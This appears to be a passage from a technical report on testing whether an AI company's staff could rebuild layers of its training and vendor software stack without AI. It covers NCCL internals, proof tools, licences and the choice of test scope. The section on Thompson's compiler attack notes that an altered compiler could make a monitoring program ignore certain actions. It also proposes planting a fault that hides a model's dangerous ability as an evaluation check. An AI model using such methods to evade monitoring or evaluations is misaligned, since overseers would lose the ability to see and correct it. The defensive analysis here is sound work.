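Muon isn't settled either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says it reaches the same loss in roughly half the steps, but *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) argues that it is typically fast only early in training. Its updates tend to overshoot near a solution, and the paper's experiments suggest switching back to AdamW for the later part of a run. A rebuild specification would now have to state which weights use which optimizer, how to scale Muon's updates, and whether and when to switch. A company that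 had permanently excluded the optimizer layer in 2024 would have missed these changes, which is a practical reason to keep rate of change as a criterion for choosing layers.

### What "proven in use" requires

Engineers often justify skipping a layer by saying that it has worked for years. Safety standards have a formal version of this argument, called "proven in use". IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, allows a developer to rely on a component's record instead of showing that its makers followed the standard's design rules.

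The record has to meet strict requirements. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, which reproduces guidance from the standard's publisher, lists adequate failure records, enough data to support the claimed failure rate, and earlier conditions of use close to the new ones. If the conditions of use differ, the developer needs to do further analysis and testing. Cristal Standards (2026), a training firm, adds that the design must not have changed significantly during the period observed. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) also lists records of firmware revisions and data that separate dangerous failures from safe ones.

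For software, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) limits the argument from operating experience to the lower two of its four safety levels. The nuclear regulators are similarly cautious and say that convincing operating experience "may support" the case for existing software, alongside evidence about the product, its development and the staff.

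Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain how much experience a claim would need. If software has a constant chance p of failing in any hour, the chance of n hours without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

For 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is no worse than p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials at that rate should be at most 0.05, so n has to be at least about 3/p. Showing a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours therefore takes about 300,000 hours without failure, or 34 years on one machine. A thousand machines would take only 300 hours, but a thousand GPUs working on the same training job don't really count as a thousand separate trials.

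The calculation also assumes that future inputs will follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, and that someone noticed every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood mention software whose developer had assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. If no one had ever used the software near a jammer, its record could not have shown that it depended on GPS.

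Training code is especially hard to judge by its version and failure records. Argonne's engineers merged outside changes into their training library almost daily, and on a strict reading each change that affects a layer restarts that layer's count. Silent failures also leave no record, so users of DeepSpeed's faulty optimizer could have logged thousands of hours without recording a failure. Years of use are good evidence that a layer won't crash but much weaker evidence that its results are right.

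### Ariane 5 and Fogbank

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Its guidance unit ran practically the same software as Ariane 4's, where it had worked well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to code that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this code kept running after lift-off so the launch team could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons".

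Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and a number related to that velocity became too large for the program to convert. Engineers had identified seven variables with this risk but protected only four, because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and believed the other three would stay within safe limits. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit, which ran the same software, failed about 0.05 seconds later.

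The "same use" condition failed here. A rebuild might not have helped, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. A new team working from that document could have made the same assumption. The Board found that a ground test with simulated signals from the expected flight would have exposed the fault.

An AI company can make a similar mistake when it moves to longer texts. One common 16-bit format can store every whole number up to 2,048 exactly, but rounds 2,049 to 2,048. Code that keeps token positions in this format would pass every test on texts of 2,000 tokens, but give some neighbouring tokens the same position in longer texts. The company can catch this without a rebuild by repeating the checks whenever the length, type or volume of a layer's input changes.

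Fogbank, a classified material used in some US nuclear warheads, is a better argument for rebuilding. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had to make it again to refurbish the W76 warhead. The GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, says that the agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made in the 1980s and that almost all the experts had retired or left. In 2000 the NNSA considered an alternative that was easier to make, but rejected it because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. The problems delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.

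The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains the technical fault, which the GAO report does not, drawing on a journal from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new material was purer than the original. The warhead turned out to need the missing impurity, so they had to change the process to restore it.

The NNSA denied having lost the knowledge. It said that any new production line for such a complex material would run into difficulties, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder (statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). Even by the NNSA's account, the written records weren't enough.

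The NNSA also had something close to a rebuild test, a surviving small pilot plant that it used from 2000 to 2003 before moving the money elsewhere. When work resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected product quality. GAO criticised the agency for doing less of this work than it had planned. But the pilot plant didn't prevent the faulty batches of March 2007, so a small rebuild can miss problems that matter in full production.

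Unlike with Fogbank, a company can keep an old program and run an exact copy, so the Fogbank case is most relevant when the old code is unavailable or no longer trustworthy. But code can also have accidental behaviour that other code depends on, like the impurity in Fogbank. Suppose an old data loader drops empty documents by accident. A cleaner rewrite keeps them and passes its own tests, but the loss code divides by the number of tokens, so an empty document makes it divide by zero. If a company decides to skip a layer, the people who know it should at least write down its odd behaviour and what depends on it.

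### Proofs that two programs match

Machine-checked proofs could make some rebuilding unnecessary. TrainVerify, a 2025 tool, starts with a simple description of a model and tries to prove that a plan for running it on many GPUs computes the same thing. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) explains that TrainVerify handles very large models by working through them in stages and replacing large tables of numbers with smaller ones.

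A small multiplication shows what such a proof adds to a test. One device calculates 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If two GPUs share the work, one calculates 3, the other 8, and they add the results. A test confirms that the answers match for these four numbers, while a proof covers every possible input because it uses the general rule that splitting a sum into parts and adding them later gives the same total. If the plan leaves out the final addition, the proof fails.

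Newer tools, including Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, apply many such rules at once, repeatedly, and group the equivalent forms of a program they find in a structure called an e-graph. If the simple program and the distributed one end up in the same group, they are equivalent. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* extends the idea to versions of a model in different frameworks, and its method discovers new rules as it runs.

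People still have to understand the simple program to benefit from a proof, because the tool assumes that program is correct. If the program contained the gradient accumulation bug, the tool could still prove that a distributed version matched it. An engineer who had never written the calculation by hand might see the proof and stop looking for errors.

They also need to know what "equivalent" means in a proof. A proof about exact arithmetic doesn't cover rounding errors, so the company must still set a tolerance and test the numerical results.

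The rules need checking, especially those a tool discovers automatically, because one false rule can make a wrong program look right. A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean the program is wrong, since the tool may lack a rule it needs. A proof about a plan also doesn't cover the kernels, compiler and communication software that carry it out, or an optimizer step that the plan omits. Somebody still has to check that the program on the GPUs follows the plan.

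It would make sense for participants to write the single-device program by hand and for a tool to check the company's distributed plan against it. If the tool proves the two equivalent, the company could drop the exercise of splitting the model over several GPUs, unless it wants to know whether staff could write that part in an emergency.

### Permanent exclusion or a rotating sample

Permanently excluding a layer takes little work and is easy to plan, but it gives staff no reason to stay familiar with that layer, and nobody may notice when the four conditions stop holding. The alternative is to pool the low-priority layers and test a few in each round.

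In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use a similar mixture of checks to audit training runs. The trainer records quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour, and a verifier occasionally demands a replay of part of the run. The more replays the verifier demands, the more likely it is to reject a bad run. Their experiments covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and did not measure human skill, but the same approach makes sense for layers. The company runs the quick checks on all of them and asks for the more laborious rebuilds of only a few.

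Suppose that the pool has 12 layers and the examiner draws 3 at random in each round. A given layer escapes one round with probability 9/12, or 0.75, and four rounds with probability

0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

After four rounds, about four of the 12 layers will typically still be untested. A given layer's chance of remaining untested falls below 5 percent only after 11 rounds, which take more than five years at two rounds a year.

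Drawing only from untested layers would cover all 12 in exactly four rounds. But staff could then forget about a layer as soon as they had passed its test, and by the last round they would know which three were coming. A compromise is to draw two layers from the untested ones and a third from all the others, tested or not. This covers all 12 within six rounds, and any layer can come up in any round.

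Passing one round is weak evidence about the layers that the examiner didn't draw. If staff would fail on 4 of the 12 layers, they would still have about a 25 percent chance of passing a round of three, (8 × 7 × 6)/(12 × 11 × 10). A failure is more informative, and the examiner should follow it with tests of other layers that the same team maintains.

Some events should override the draw. If a company doubles the length of text its model accepts, replaces a layer's design, or loses the last person who maintained a layer, the examiner should first repeat the low-effort checks and then include the affected layer in the next round.

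## Where should the test stop at vendor software such as CUDA and NCCL?

Most companies should put Nvidia's closed software in the trusted base and check its results from outside. NCCL is a harder case, because AI companies can read and change its source code, and some do. Participants can write NCCL's central operation themselves, which should take a day or two, and use the library for everything else.

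### Which vendor software is open

Nvidia has published the source code of NCCL since version 2.3, according to its introductory page. The BSD licence lets anyone change and redistribute the code. But the build instructions in the NCCL repository are written for a machine that already has CUDA installed, and most of CUDA is closed source.

| Software | What it does | Public source code? |
|---|---|---|
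| CUTLASS | Supplies building blocks for matrix multiplication kernels | Yes |
| NCCL | Carries out collective communication | Yes |
| Kernel modules | Form the part of the driver inside Linux | Yes |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Supply finished kernels for common operations | No |
| ptxas | Produces the chip's machine code | No |
| User-space driver | Passes programs' requests to the kernel modules | No |
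| Firmware | Starts and manages the chip | No |

Doubleword's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* explains that Nvidia's compiler command, nvcc, runs several compilers in turn. The early ones translate CUDA code into PTX, an instruction set that Nvidia documents in full but that no chip executes directly. The last, ptxas, translates PTX into SASS, the code that the chip executes. Nvidia doesn't document how SASS instructions are encoded.

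Only part of the driver is open source. In May 2022, Nvidia released the source code of its kernel modules, which run in the core of the Linux operating system and are not GPU kernels. It supports its newest chips, from the Blackwell generation on, only with the open version of these modules. The user-space half of the driver is the same closed software whichever version a company installs. According to *Open Source?*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN (cypherpunks2, 2025), the open modules also reveal less than one might expect because Nvidia has moved much of the low-level control of the chip into firmware.

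Nvidia keeps changing which parts of its software are open, so an examiner should check shortly before each test. In August 2026 it opened cuFile, its interface for moving data between storage and GPUs, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open sources cuFile API* (2026) reported. It has also published a specification for Tile IR, a second documented instruction set that *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) places alongside PTX. According to Nvidia, the final step to machine code still goes through an Nvidia compiler, in this case tileiras.

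AMD publishes far more of its software than Nvidia. Its counterpart to CUDA, ROCm, includes a public compiler, mathematics libraries and RCCL, a communication library that AMD based on NCCL. AMD also publishes manuals for the instructions its chips execute, though it supplies the firmware only in binary form. Google has open-sourced the framework JAX and the general part of its XLA compiler, but it has distributed the TPU-specific part as a binary file called libtpu. A company that uses TPUs therefore reaches closed software at a higher level of the stack than one that uses AMD's chips.

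### Ring all-reduce

The all-reduce operation gives every GPU the sum of all the gradients, and NCCL often does it by passing data around a ring.

Suppose GPU A holds the numbers 1, 2 and 3, GPU B holds 4, 5 and 6, and GPU C holds 7, 8 and 9. In each of four rounds, A sends one number to B, B sends one to C, and C sends one to A. In the first two rounds, the receiver adds the incoming number to its own. In the last two, it replaces its own number with the incoming one.

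| | GPU A | GPU B | GPU C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After round 1 | 1, 2, 12 | 5, 5, 6 | 7, 13, 9 |
| After round 2 | 1, 15, 12 | 5, 5, 18 | 12, 13, 9 |
| After round 3 | 12, 15, 12 | 5, 15, 18 | 12, 13, 18 |
| After round 4 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 |

After round 2, each GPU has one finished sum: A has 15, B has 18 and C has 12. The other two rounds only distribute these sums.

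With p GPUs, the program cuts the data into p segments. Each GPU sends one segment in each of p − 1 adding rounds and p − 1 copying rounds, so for data of size D it sends

2(p − 1)/p × D.

When 8 GPUs in a ring each hold 16 gigabytes of gradients and add them up, each GPU sends 2 × 7/8 × 16 = 28 gigabytes. If one GPU instead collected all the gradients and sent the results back, it would receive 112 gigabytes and send 112. In a ring, each GPU sends less than twice the data size, however many GPUs take part.

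Nvidia's test program for NCCL uses the same factor to calculate speed, as a forum thread called *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* explains. If the 16 gigabytes take 0.1 seconds, the program divides the size by the time to get 160 gigabytes per second, then multiplies by 1.75 to get 280. Engineers can compare the 280 with the speed of the links between the GPUs.

The ring is one source of the rounding differences between parallel and single-device training, because it adds the first number in the order A, B, C, the second in the order B, C, A, and the third in the order C, A, B. The GPUs still end up with identical sums, because one GPU finishes each sum and the others copy it.

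Participants could write this in a few dozen lines, using NCCL only to send and receive. If every GPU waits for its neighbour to accept data before accepting any itself, they all wait forever, which is easy to notice. A worse mistake is to mishandle data that doesn't divide evenly among the GPUs. With 10 numbers and 4 GPUs, a program that uses segments of two numbers sums only eight. The weights for the other two then drift apart across the GPUs while training continues. The examiner should therefore include data sizes that aren't multiples of the number of GPUs.

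### What NCCL adds to the ring

NCCL is much longer than a few dozen lines because it has to be fast on many kinds of hardware. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies version 2.19.1 and describes the library's internal design as largely opaque, even though the source is public. It cites the questions engineers often post on the project's GitHub page about how NCCL works. Three of the paper's nine authors work at Nvidia, so it was not written entirely by outsiders.

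NCCL first divides the data into channels, which run in parallel on different parts of the GPU and can send data through different network cards. It then chooses one of three protocols for moving the data.

| Protocol | What travels together | Share of peak speed | Delay per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Large blocks | Nearly all | About 6 microseconds |
| LL | 4 bytes of data and a 4-byte flag | 25 to 50 percent | About 1 microsecond |
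| LL128 | 120 bytes of data and an 8-byte flag | About 95 percent | About 2 microseconds |

In NCCL's Simple protocol, the receiver waits until a whole block is ready, while LL and LL128 send a flag with the data to show that it is valid. LL128 depends on hardware that writes all 128 bytes at once. If the hardware split the write, the flag could arrive before some of the data, and the receiver would add old numbers to the gradient without an error message. NCCL turns LL128 off on systems that can't guarantee such writes.

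NCCL also has to choose how data travels. Inside one machine, it can use Nvidia's own links, the PCIe connection or main memory. Between machines, it can use a fast network that reads GPU memory directly or fall back on ordinary internet protocols.

A ring is slow for small amounts of data because every round adds a delay. A ring of 1,000 GPUs needs 1,998 rounds, and at 6 microseconds each the delays add up to about 12 milliseconds. NCCL can instead use a tree, in which each GPU combines its data with that of two others and passes the result up. A tree of 1,000 GPUs is about 10 levels deep, so going up and back down takes roughly 20 hops, or 0.12 milliseconds.

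NCCL's tree algorithm adds numbers in a different order from its ring algorithm. Because NCCL chooses the algorithm while the program runs, the last digits of a gradient can depend on its size in bytes or on how the machines are connected. An examiner who wants repeatable results should fix the algorithm and the protocol in advance.

NCCL alone wasn't enough for Meta at the largest scale, so the company built NCCLX on top of it for its Llama 4 models (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*). In Meta's network, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. NCCL also used part of the GPU to manage transfers and copied data into temporary buffers. NCCLX adds Meta's own transport layer, which schedules transfers on the CPU and, where possible, sends data without those intermediate copies.

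NCCLX cut the time for a training step by up to 12 percent compared with NCCL. Training started up to 11 times as fast on about 96,000 GPUs, and delays in generating text from one of the models fell by 15 to 80 percent. The paper has 38 authors, which gives a rough idea of the effort, and NCCLX still uses the original NCCL code for some operations. *HCCL* (2026) describes a separate library that Meta wrote for the chips it designs itself.

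A company that uses NCCL without changing it would learn little from asking staff to rebuild all of this. But Meta's staff wrote the new transport layer and could forget how it works, and Nvidia won't repair it for them. Any company that has changed a vendor's library should treat its own changes as a layer that the test can cover.

### Outsiders who replaced vendor software

Several groups have replaced cuBLAS for particular calculations. DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* multiplies matrices in an 8-bit format with one main kernel function of about 300 lines. DeepSeek reports that it matches or beats expert-tuned libraries across a range of matrix sizes. The hardware keeps imprecise running totals in this format, so *DeepGEMM* regularly moves them to more precise arithmetic elsewhere on the chip. The 300 lines still depend on Nvidia's compiler and driver. By 2026, *DeepGEMM* had grown to cover many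 more operations, so a test based on the current version would be much larger.

Individuals can do this too. *Outperforming cuBLAS on NVFP4*, an individual's blog post, describes a kernel that beat cuBLAS by 4.7 percent on a recent chip, at one matrix size in a 4-bit format. CloudRift's *Surfacing a 60% performance bug in cuBLAS* describes a fault that makes the library choose a poor kernel. No public setting avoids the fault for exact 32-bit arithmetic. A company affected by it can wait for Nvidia to fix it or write its own kernel, so it helps to employ someone who has written one before.

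These replacements cover a few operations at a time, while cuBLAS has to perform reasonably well on a vast number of sizes and formats. Beating it at one size is a realistic exercise for a specialist, but replacing the whole library is not.

One level down, outsiders have written assemblers without help from Nvidia's documentation. An assembler turns written instructions into machine code. Zhang, in *KeplerAs is opensource now*, announced one for Nvidia's Kepler chips. Its matrix multiplication example reached 88 percent of the chip's maximum speed and ran 15 percent faster than cuBLAS. Each new instruction set means starting the work again. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) used an independent assembler called cuAssembler on chips up to the Hopper generation, but its tools don't yet support the instructions of the newer Blackwell chips.

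Other projects bypass the closed driver. *LibreCUDA* loads compiled CUDA programs onto the chip by communicating directly with the open kernel modules. The framework tinygrad can run programs on Nvidia's chips either through CUDA or through its own route. Its developer, Tiny Corp, also got an Nvidia RTX 5090 card working with a Mac. According to TechSpot, the first word of a reply appeared three to four times sooner than with the Mac's own graphics system, but a popular program running on that system was about ten times faster overall. The software moved 33 gigabytes per second to and from the card's memory, less than 2 percent of the 1,800 it can handle. The tester blamed inefficient kernels, and a working driver doesn't supply efficient ones.

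*Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) describes the most complete replacement, CUDA++, which runs programs on one Nvidia desktop machine without any of Nvidia's user-space software. Stapleton first wrote about 900 lines of code to do the driver's work, using the public code of the kernel modules as a guide. To recover the undocumented machine code, he compiled small programs with Nvidia's compiler and studied the results, along with an open-source compiler and the chip's behaviour. He adjusted his models of the chip's arithmetic until one matched every output bit for bit.

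The first program ran on 26 September 2026. By 21 October, the machine was running a language model with 35 billion weights, and its output matched that of an exact reference version identically. The software read memory at 195 gigabytes per second, about 71 percent of the 273 that Nvidia advertises for the machine.

AI agents wrote the code under Stapleton's direction, so this doesn't show that people could do the same in a rebuild test. CUDA++ also still uses Nvidia's open kernel module, and it can't replace the firmware because the chip accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia.

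### What the licence allows

A company should read Nvidia's licence before it asks anyone to work below the open libraries. Nvidia's *EULA* (2025), the licence for CUDA 13.0, forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble any part of the toolkit. It also forbids them to do this to the toolkit's output in order to run that output on other companies' chips. Nvidia (2026) has since released CUDA 13.5, so the terms may have changed.

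The rule about output is the newer of the two. Tom's Hardware found it in the terms installed with CUDA 11.6 but not in those for 11.4 and 11.5. The rule seemed aimed at ZLUDA, a tool for running CUDA programs on other chips, and at some Chinese chip makers.

Neither rule stops participants from writing a ring all-reduce or a matrix kernel, or from compiling their own source code for another company's chip. The rules are less clear about work on the assembler. Someone who studies the machine code of their own small program, for use on an Nvidia chip, isn't translating it for a competitor, and Nvidia supplies tools for disassembling compiled programs. But a lawyer would need to judge whether a particular method counts as reverse engineering the toolkit, and the answer may differ between countries.

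### Four places to stop

The examiner can stop the test at any of four main levels. The effort figures below are rough guesses for a small team working without AI, based on the Stanford assignments and the projects above. Each level includes the work of the levels before it.

| Where the test stops | What participants write | What the examiner supplies | Likely effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above all vendor libraries | Model code, optimizer and parallel training | cuBLAS, NCCL and everything below | Days to weeks |
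| Below the open libraries | A ring all-reduce and a plain matrix kernel | CUDA's compiler, the driver and the firmware | One or two more weeks |
| At the documented instruction set | Kernels in PTX, or a small compiler that produces PTX | ptxas, the driver and the firmware | Several more weeks |
| At the hardware | An assembler and a user-space driver | The chip and its signed firmware | Many months, perhaps years |

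A test that stops above every vendor library checks whether people understand training and can use the libraries correctly. Most of the silent training-code failures described earlier, including the errors in gradient accumulation and clipping, were at this level or higher. A participant can pass without knowing how a sum reaches the other GPUs, but might then struggle to explain why a run hangs or why two copies of a weight differ.

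Going below the open libraries fills that gap with modest effort, as long as the examiner doesn't ask for speed. CUTLASS and NCCL are good references because participants can read them after the test and compare the design decisions with their own. The examiner can let participants keep NCCL's basic send and receive functions, or have them replace those too with ordinary network connections. The second version is slower but shows that the staff could move data without NCCL.

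If the test stops at the documented instruction set, participants have to decide how to divide work among the chip's threads and where to store each number. This mostly tests compiler skills, which few AI companies need to restore service or check a safety claim, though a company that maintains its own kernel language may. On Nvidia's chips, the documented instruction set, PTX, is also an awkward place to stop because Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, can still rearrange what participants wrote. AMD's chips execute the documented instructions directly, so participants can see exactly what will run.

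If the test extends down to the hardware, it becomes a research project. Participants would spend much of their time discovering facts that Nvidia already knows, such as how the chip encodes an instruction. Even the arithmetic can require reverse engineering. *SFU-Sim* (2026) reverse-engineers, bit for bit, a single Nvidia unit that approximates functions such as sines and exponentials.

The second level is therefore the lowest that makes sense for most companies, and it makes sense for only a few participants. The other participants can stop at the first level.

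### Why source code can't vouch for its compiler

Wherever the test stops, participants depend on software they didn't write. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how serious this can be in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson imagined an attacker who alters a compiler in two ways. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it secretly adds a password the attacker chose. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both alterations. The attacker then removes every trace from the compiler's source code, so anyone who reads the source of either program will find nothing wrong. But if they use the altered compiler to compile the compiler's clean source, they get another altered compiler.

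The same could happen to a rebuilt layer. Even if engineers wrote a monitoring program honestly, an altered compiler could make it ignore certain actions. Writing the code by hand gives some protection because the compiler has to recognise the program it targets, and one that recognises a widely used program may not recognise a version written last week. A more general attack might still work.

David A. Wheeler answered Thompson with a method called diverse double-compiling, which he described most fully in a 2009 dissertation. It requires the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from a different origin.

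1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result, X, should behave as the source describes, though its machine code will look different.
2. Use X to compile the same source code again. Call the result Y.
3. Use the suspect compiler to compile its own source code. Call the result Z.
4. Compare Y and Z byte by byte.

If the suspect compiler is unaltered, it and X are two forms of the same program, so they should turn the same source into identical files. If the suspect compiler adds something that isn't in its source, Z will contain it and Y won't. The second compiler mustn't contain the same alteration, but it doesn't have to be good or even generally trustworthy. Compilation also has to be repeatable, since a compiler that writes the date into its output would cause a false alarm.

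A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read the source, because an attacker could have left a backdoor there in plain view.

Customers can't use this method on ptxas because Nvidia doesn't publish its source code, though Nvidia could use it internally. The source code of AMD's compiler is public, so a customer could build it with two unrelated compilers and compare the results. Writing a kernel in a different language may not help an Nvidia customer much either. Triton, the language in Stanford's course, also produces PTX and normally relies on ptxas for the last step, so a fault in ptxas can affect both versions.

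Ordinary compiler bugs are a more likely threat than Thompson's attack, as the fault in Anthropic's sampling code showed. The same outside checks can find some cases of each.

### Checking vendor software from outside

A conformance test runs the software on inputs for which the examiner already knows the correct outputs. Matrix multiplication doesn't need a tolerance if the inputs are small whole numbers. If every entry is between 0 and 8 and each result adds up 4,096 products, the largest possible total is 4,096 × 64 = 262,144. A 32-bit floating-point number can store every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, so the answer must be exact regardless of the order of addition. Hardware that drops digits from its running totals could fail this test, which would alert the company to the problem DeepSeek had to work around. The examiner should also test ordinary fractions with a tolerance,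 since whole numbers reveal little about normal rounding.

For all-reduce, the tester can choose inputs so that a wrong sum shows which GPU's contribution was mishandled. If the first of 8 GPUs contributes 1, the second 4, the third 16 and so on, multiplying by 4 each time, the correct sum is 21,845. Leaving out the third GPU gives 21,829, and counting it twice gives 21,861. The values should also vary by position within each GPU's input, or the test will miss segments that arrive in the wrong place.

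Nvidia keeps a set of tests for NCCL in a separate public repository. The example command in its instructions runs the tests on data sizes from 8 bytes to 256 megabytes, doubling each time. This exercises several of the library's protocols, but every size is a power of two, so the larger ones divide evenly among 8 GPUs. A company should add some sizes that don't divide evenly.

A test can sometimes cover every case when a function takes a single 32-bit input. Stapleton tested nine mathematical functions on all 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. At 10 billion calculations a second, each function would take less than half a second. A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, which would take about 58 years at the same rate. Complete tests are therefore possible for a function such as a sine but not for a matrix multiplication.

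Another check is to run the same model on two vendors' chips and compare the token probabilities. This replaces the chip, firmware, driver and math library at once, without anyone rebuilding them. Companies that already serve a model on more than one kind of chip can do this with little extra work. Others would have to rent the second kind and adapt their software, which could take weeks for an unusual model.

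Two vendors' software isn't fully independent, though. RCCL shares code with NCCL, so both could contain the same mistake. The early stages of Nvidia's and AMD's compilers both build on LLVM, a public collection of compiler parts, and PyTorch runs on top of both vendors' software. If the two chips give different results, repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor is slow but can show which result is closer to the right answer.

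### How regulated industries handle bought-in software

Medical device manufacturers face the same problem when they use an operating system they didn't write. The international standard IEC 62304 calls this "software of unknown provenance". Manufacturers can use it without rebuilding it, but they must record its name, maker and exact version, and review the maker's published list of known faults for anything that could endanger a patient. For all but the least risky software, they must also specify what they need it to do and what hardware and other software it requires.

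In aviation, developers who rely on a tool's output without checking it have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its job. A compiler usually doesn't need to be qualified, because developers test the compiled program. For the most critical software, they also have to check any machine code the compiler added that doesn't correspond to the source code.

An AI company can adopt most of this with little effort. It would record the exact versions of CUDA, NCCL, the driver and the firmware used in each training run, and what it relies on each one to do. Before an upgrade, someone would read the vendor's list of known faults and repeat the conformance tests. The tests are still needed because the list covers only faults that the vendor has found and published.

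The company can't pass this responsibility to Nvidia under the standard terms, because Nvidia supplies the toolkit "as is" and caps its liability at ten US dollars. The licence also states that Nvidia hasn't tested or certified the toolkit for systems whose failure could threaten human life or cause catastrophic damage. Its examples are aircraft, medical and military systems, and it doesn't mention software for training language models. Still, a company that builds a safety argument on this toolkit has to supply the evidence itself.

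### Who should test the vendor

The best reason to leave vendor software out of the test is that a company can't lose knowledge it never had. If none of its engineers ever knew how Nvidia's ptxas compiler works, they haven't lost that skill by relying on AI. The company has always depended on Nvidia to repair the compiler, and when a new version fails, its staff can usually go back to the previous one while they wait.

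But a company can lose the ability to recognise a vendor's fault. When a training run produces bad numbers, someone has to work out whether the cause is in the company's code, NCCL or the chip. Engineers who have written even a simple all-reduce know what to measure at each step. Those who have only called the library may spend days looking in the wrong place, or send Nvidia a report too vague to act on. An examiner can test this skill by planting a fault in a copy of NCCL and asking staff to find it without AI.

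Vendors also use AI to write software. VibeTensor came from Nvidia, but it was a research project and doesn't show how much of CUDA or cuBLAS agents wrote. If a vendor's engineers stopped writing compilers by hand, every customer would depend on skills that might be fading, and no customer's own test would reveal it. Nvidia is much better placed than its customers to run a rebuild test on its closed software, because it has the source code, the specifications and the people who wrote earlier versions.

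A large customer could ask for such a test when it negotiates a purchase. To make the request useful, it could name one component, such as the part of ptxas that assigns values to registers, the chip's fastest storage, and ask when people last rebuilt or repaired it without AI. Nvidia might refuse to reveal details of a closed product, but it could let an outside examiner watch the test and report only the result. Smaller customers have less bargaining power and would have to rely on outside checks.

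## How would a tester settle the scope under a fixed budget?

A tester should first list the jobs the company must get right, then trace each job to the layers it depends on, and then compare how much work each layer would take to test. Financial regulators already make banks choose the scope of their tests in roughly this order. At a hypothetical AI company, 10 person-weeks would cover three layers and 40 would cover seven. The choice of layers depends much more on the purpose of the test than on the exact weights used in the comparison.

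### How banks choose what to test

The European Union requires its most important financial firms to let testers attack their live systems. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the firm proposes the scope, and both its board and the supervising authority must approve it. For each critical function, the firm must consider its importance to the financial system and to the firm's daily business, whether something else could replace it, its links with other functions, its location, how far other firms depend on it, and any intelligence about threats to it. The attack then lasts at least 12 weeks and follows at least three scenarios.

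These rules are based on TIBER-EU, a testing framework from the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) asks the firm to list every critical function and give a reason for including or omitting each. The firm then names the systems beneath each function, notes which ones an outside supplier runs, and sets "flags", concrete results that would show an attack had worked. In one of the ECB's examples, a bank sends messages for interbank payments through a gateway, and the flag for the gateway is to steal money by changing the receiving account.

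British banks and insurers have to identify their "important business services". *Operational resilience* (2022), guidance from their supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, calls for a fairly short list of services to people outside the firm. An internal service such as payroll doesn't belong on the list by itself. But if a trade can't go ahead until the risk department clears it, the clearance process is part of the trading service, and the firm has to protect that process too.

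An AI company's list of jobs might include answering users' requests, deciding whether a model is safe to release, stopping an agent that does something harmful, and reporting truthfully how it trained a model. Each job depends on several layers. The release decision, for example, depends on test scores from the evaluation harness. The harness scores answers from the inference engine, which needs the model code and the tokenizer. A flag for this job could be a planted fault that makes a model appear to lack a dangerous ability.

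The practice of writing down the reasons for omissions is also worth copying. If the company leaves out the inference engine because people still repair it by hand, a later examiner can check whether that remains true.

British supervisors expect firms to plan for bad data as well as outages, because a service that keeps running on unreliable data is still failing. For an AI company, this means planning for silent failures. The supervisors also expect more frequent testing where operations change more often.

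The European tests show whether staff notice and stop an attack, and the British ones show whether a firm can recover from a disruption, but neither shows whether anyone could write the software again. The rules also don't weigh a function's value against the cost of testing it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) deals with cost mainly by spacing the tests, normally three years apart. An examiner with 10 person-weeks still needs a way to choose between layers.

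### Twelve layers scored

The imaginary company is the one from the earlier tokenizer and harness examples. It has since looked up who wrote the recent changes to each layer. The scores are illustrative, run from 1 to 3, and assume the company wants to check safety claims. "Mixed" means that people and agents each wrote a good part of the recent changes.

| Layer | Severity | Difficulty of noticing | Dependents | Rate of change | Lack of human practice |
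|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 2: model learns from the wrong text | 3: loss looks normal | 2: every training run | 2: new sources for each model | 2: mixed |
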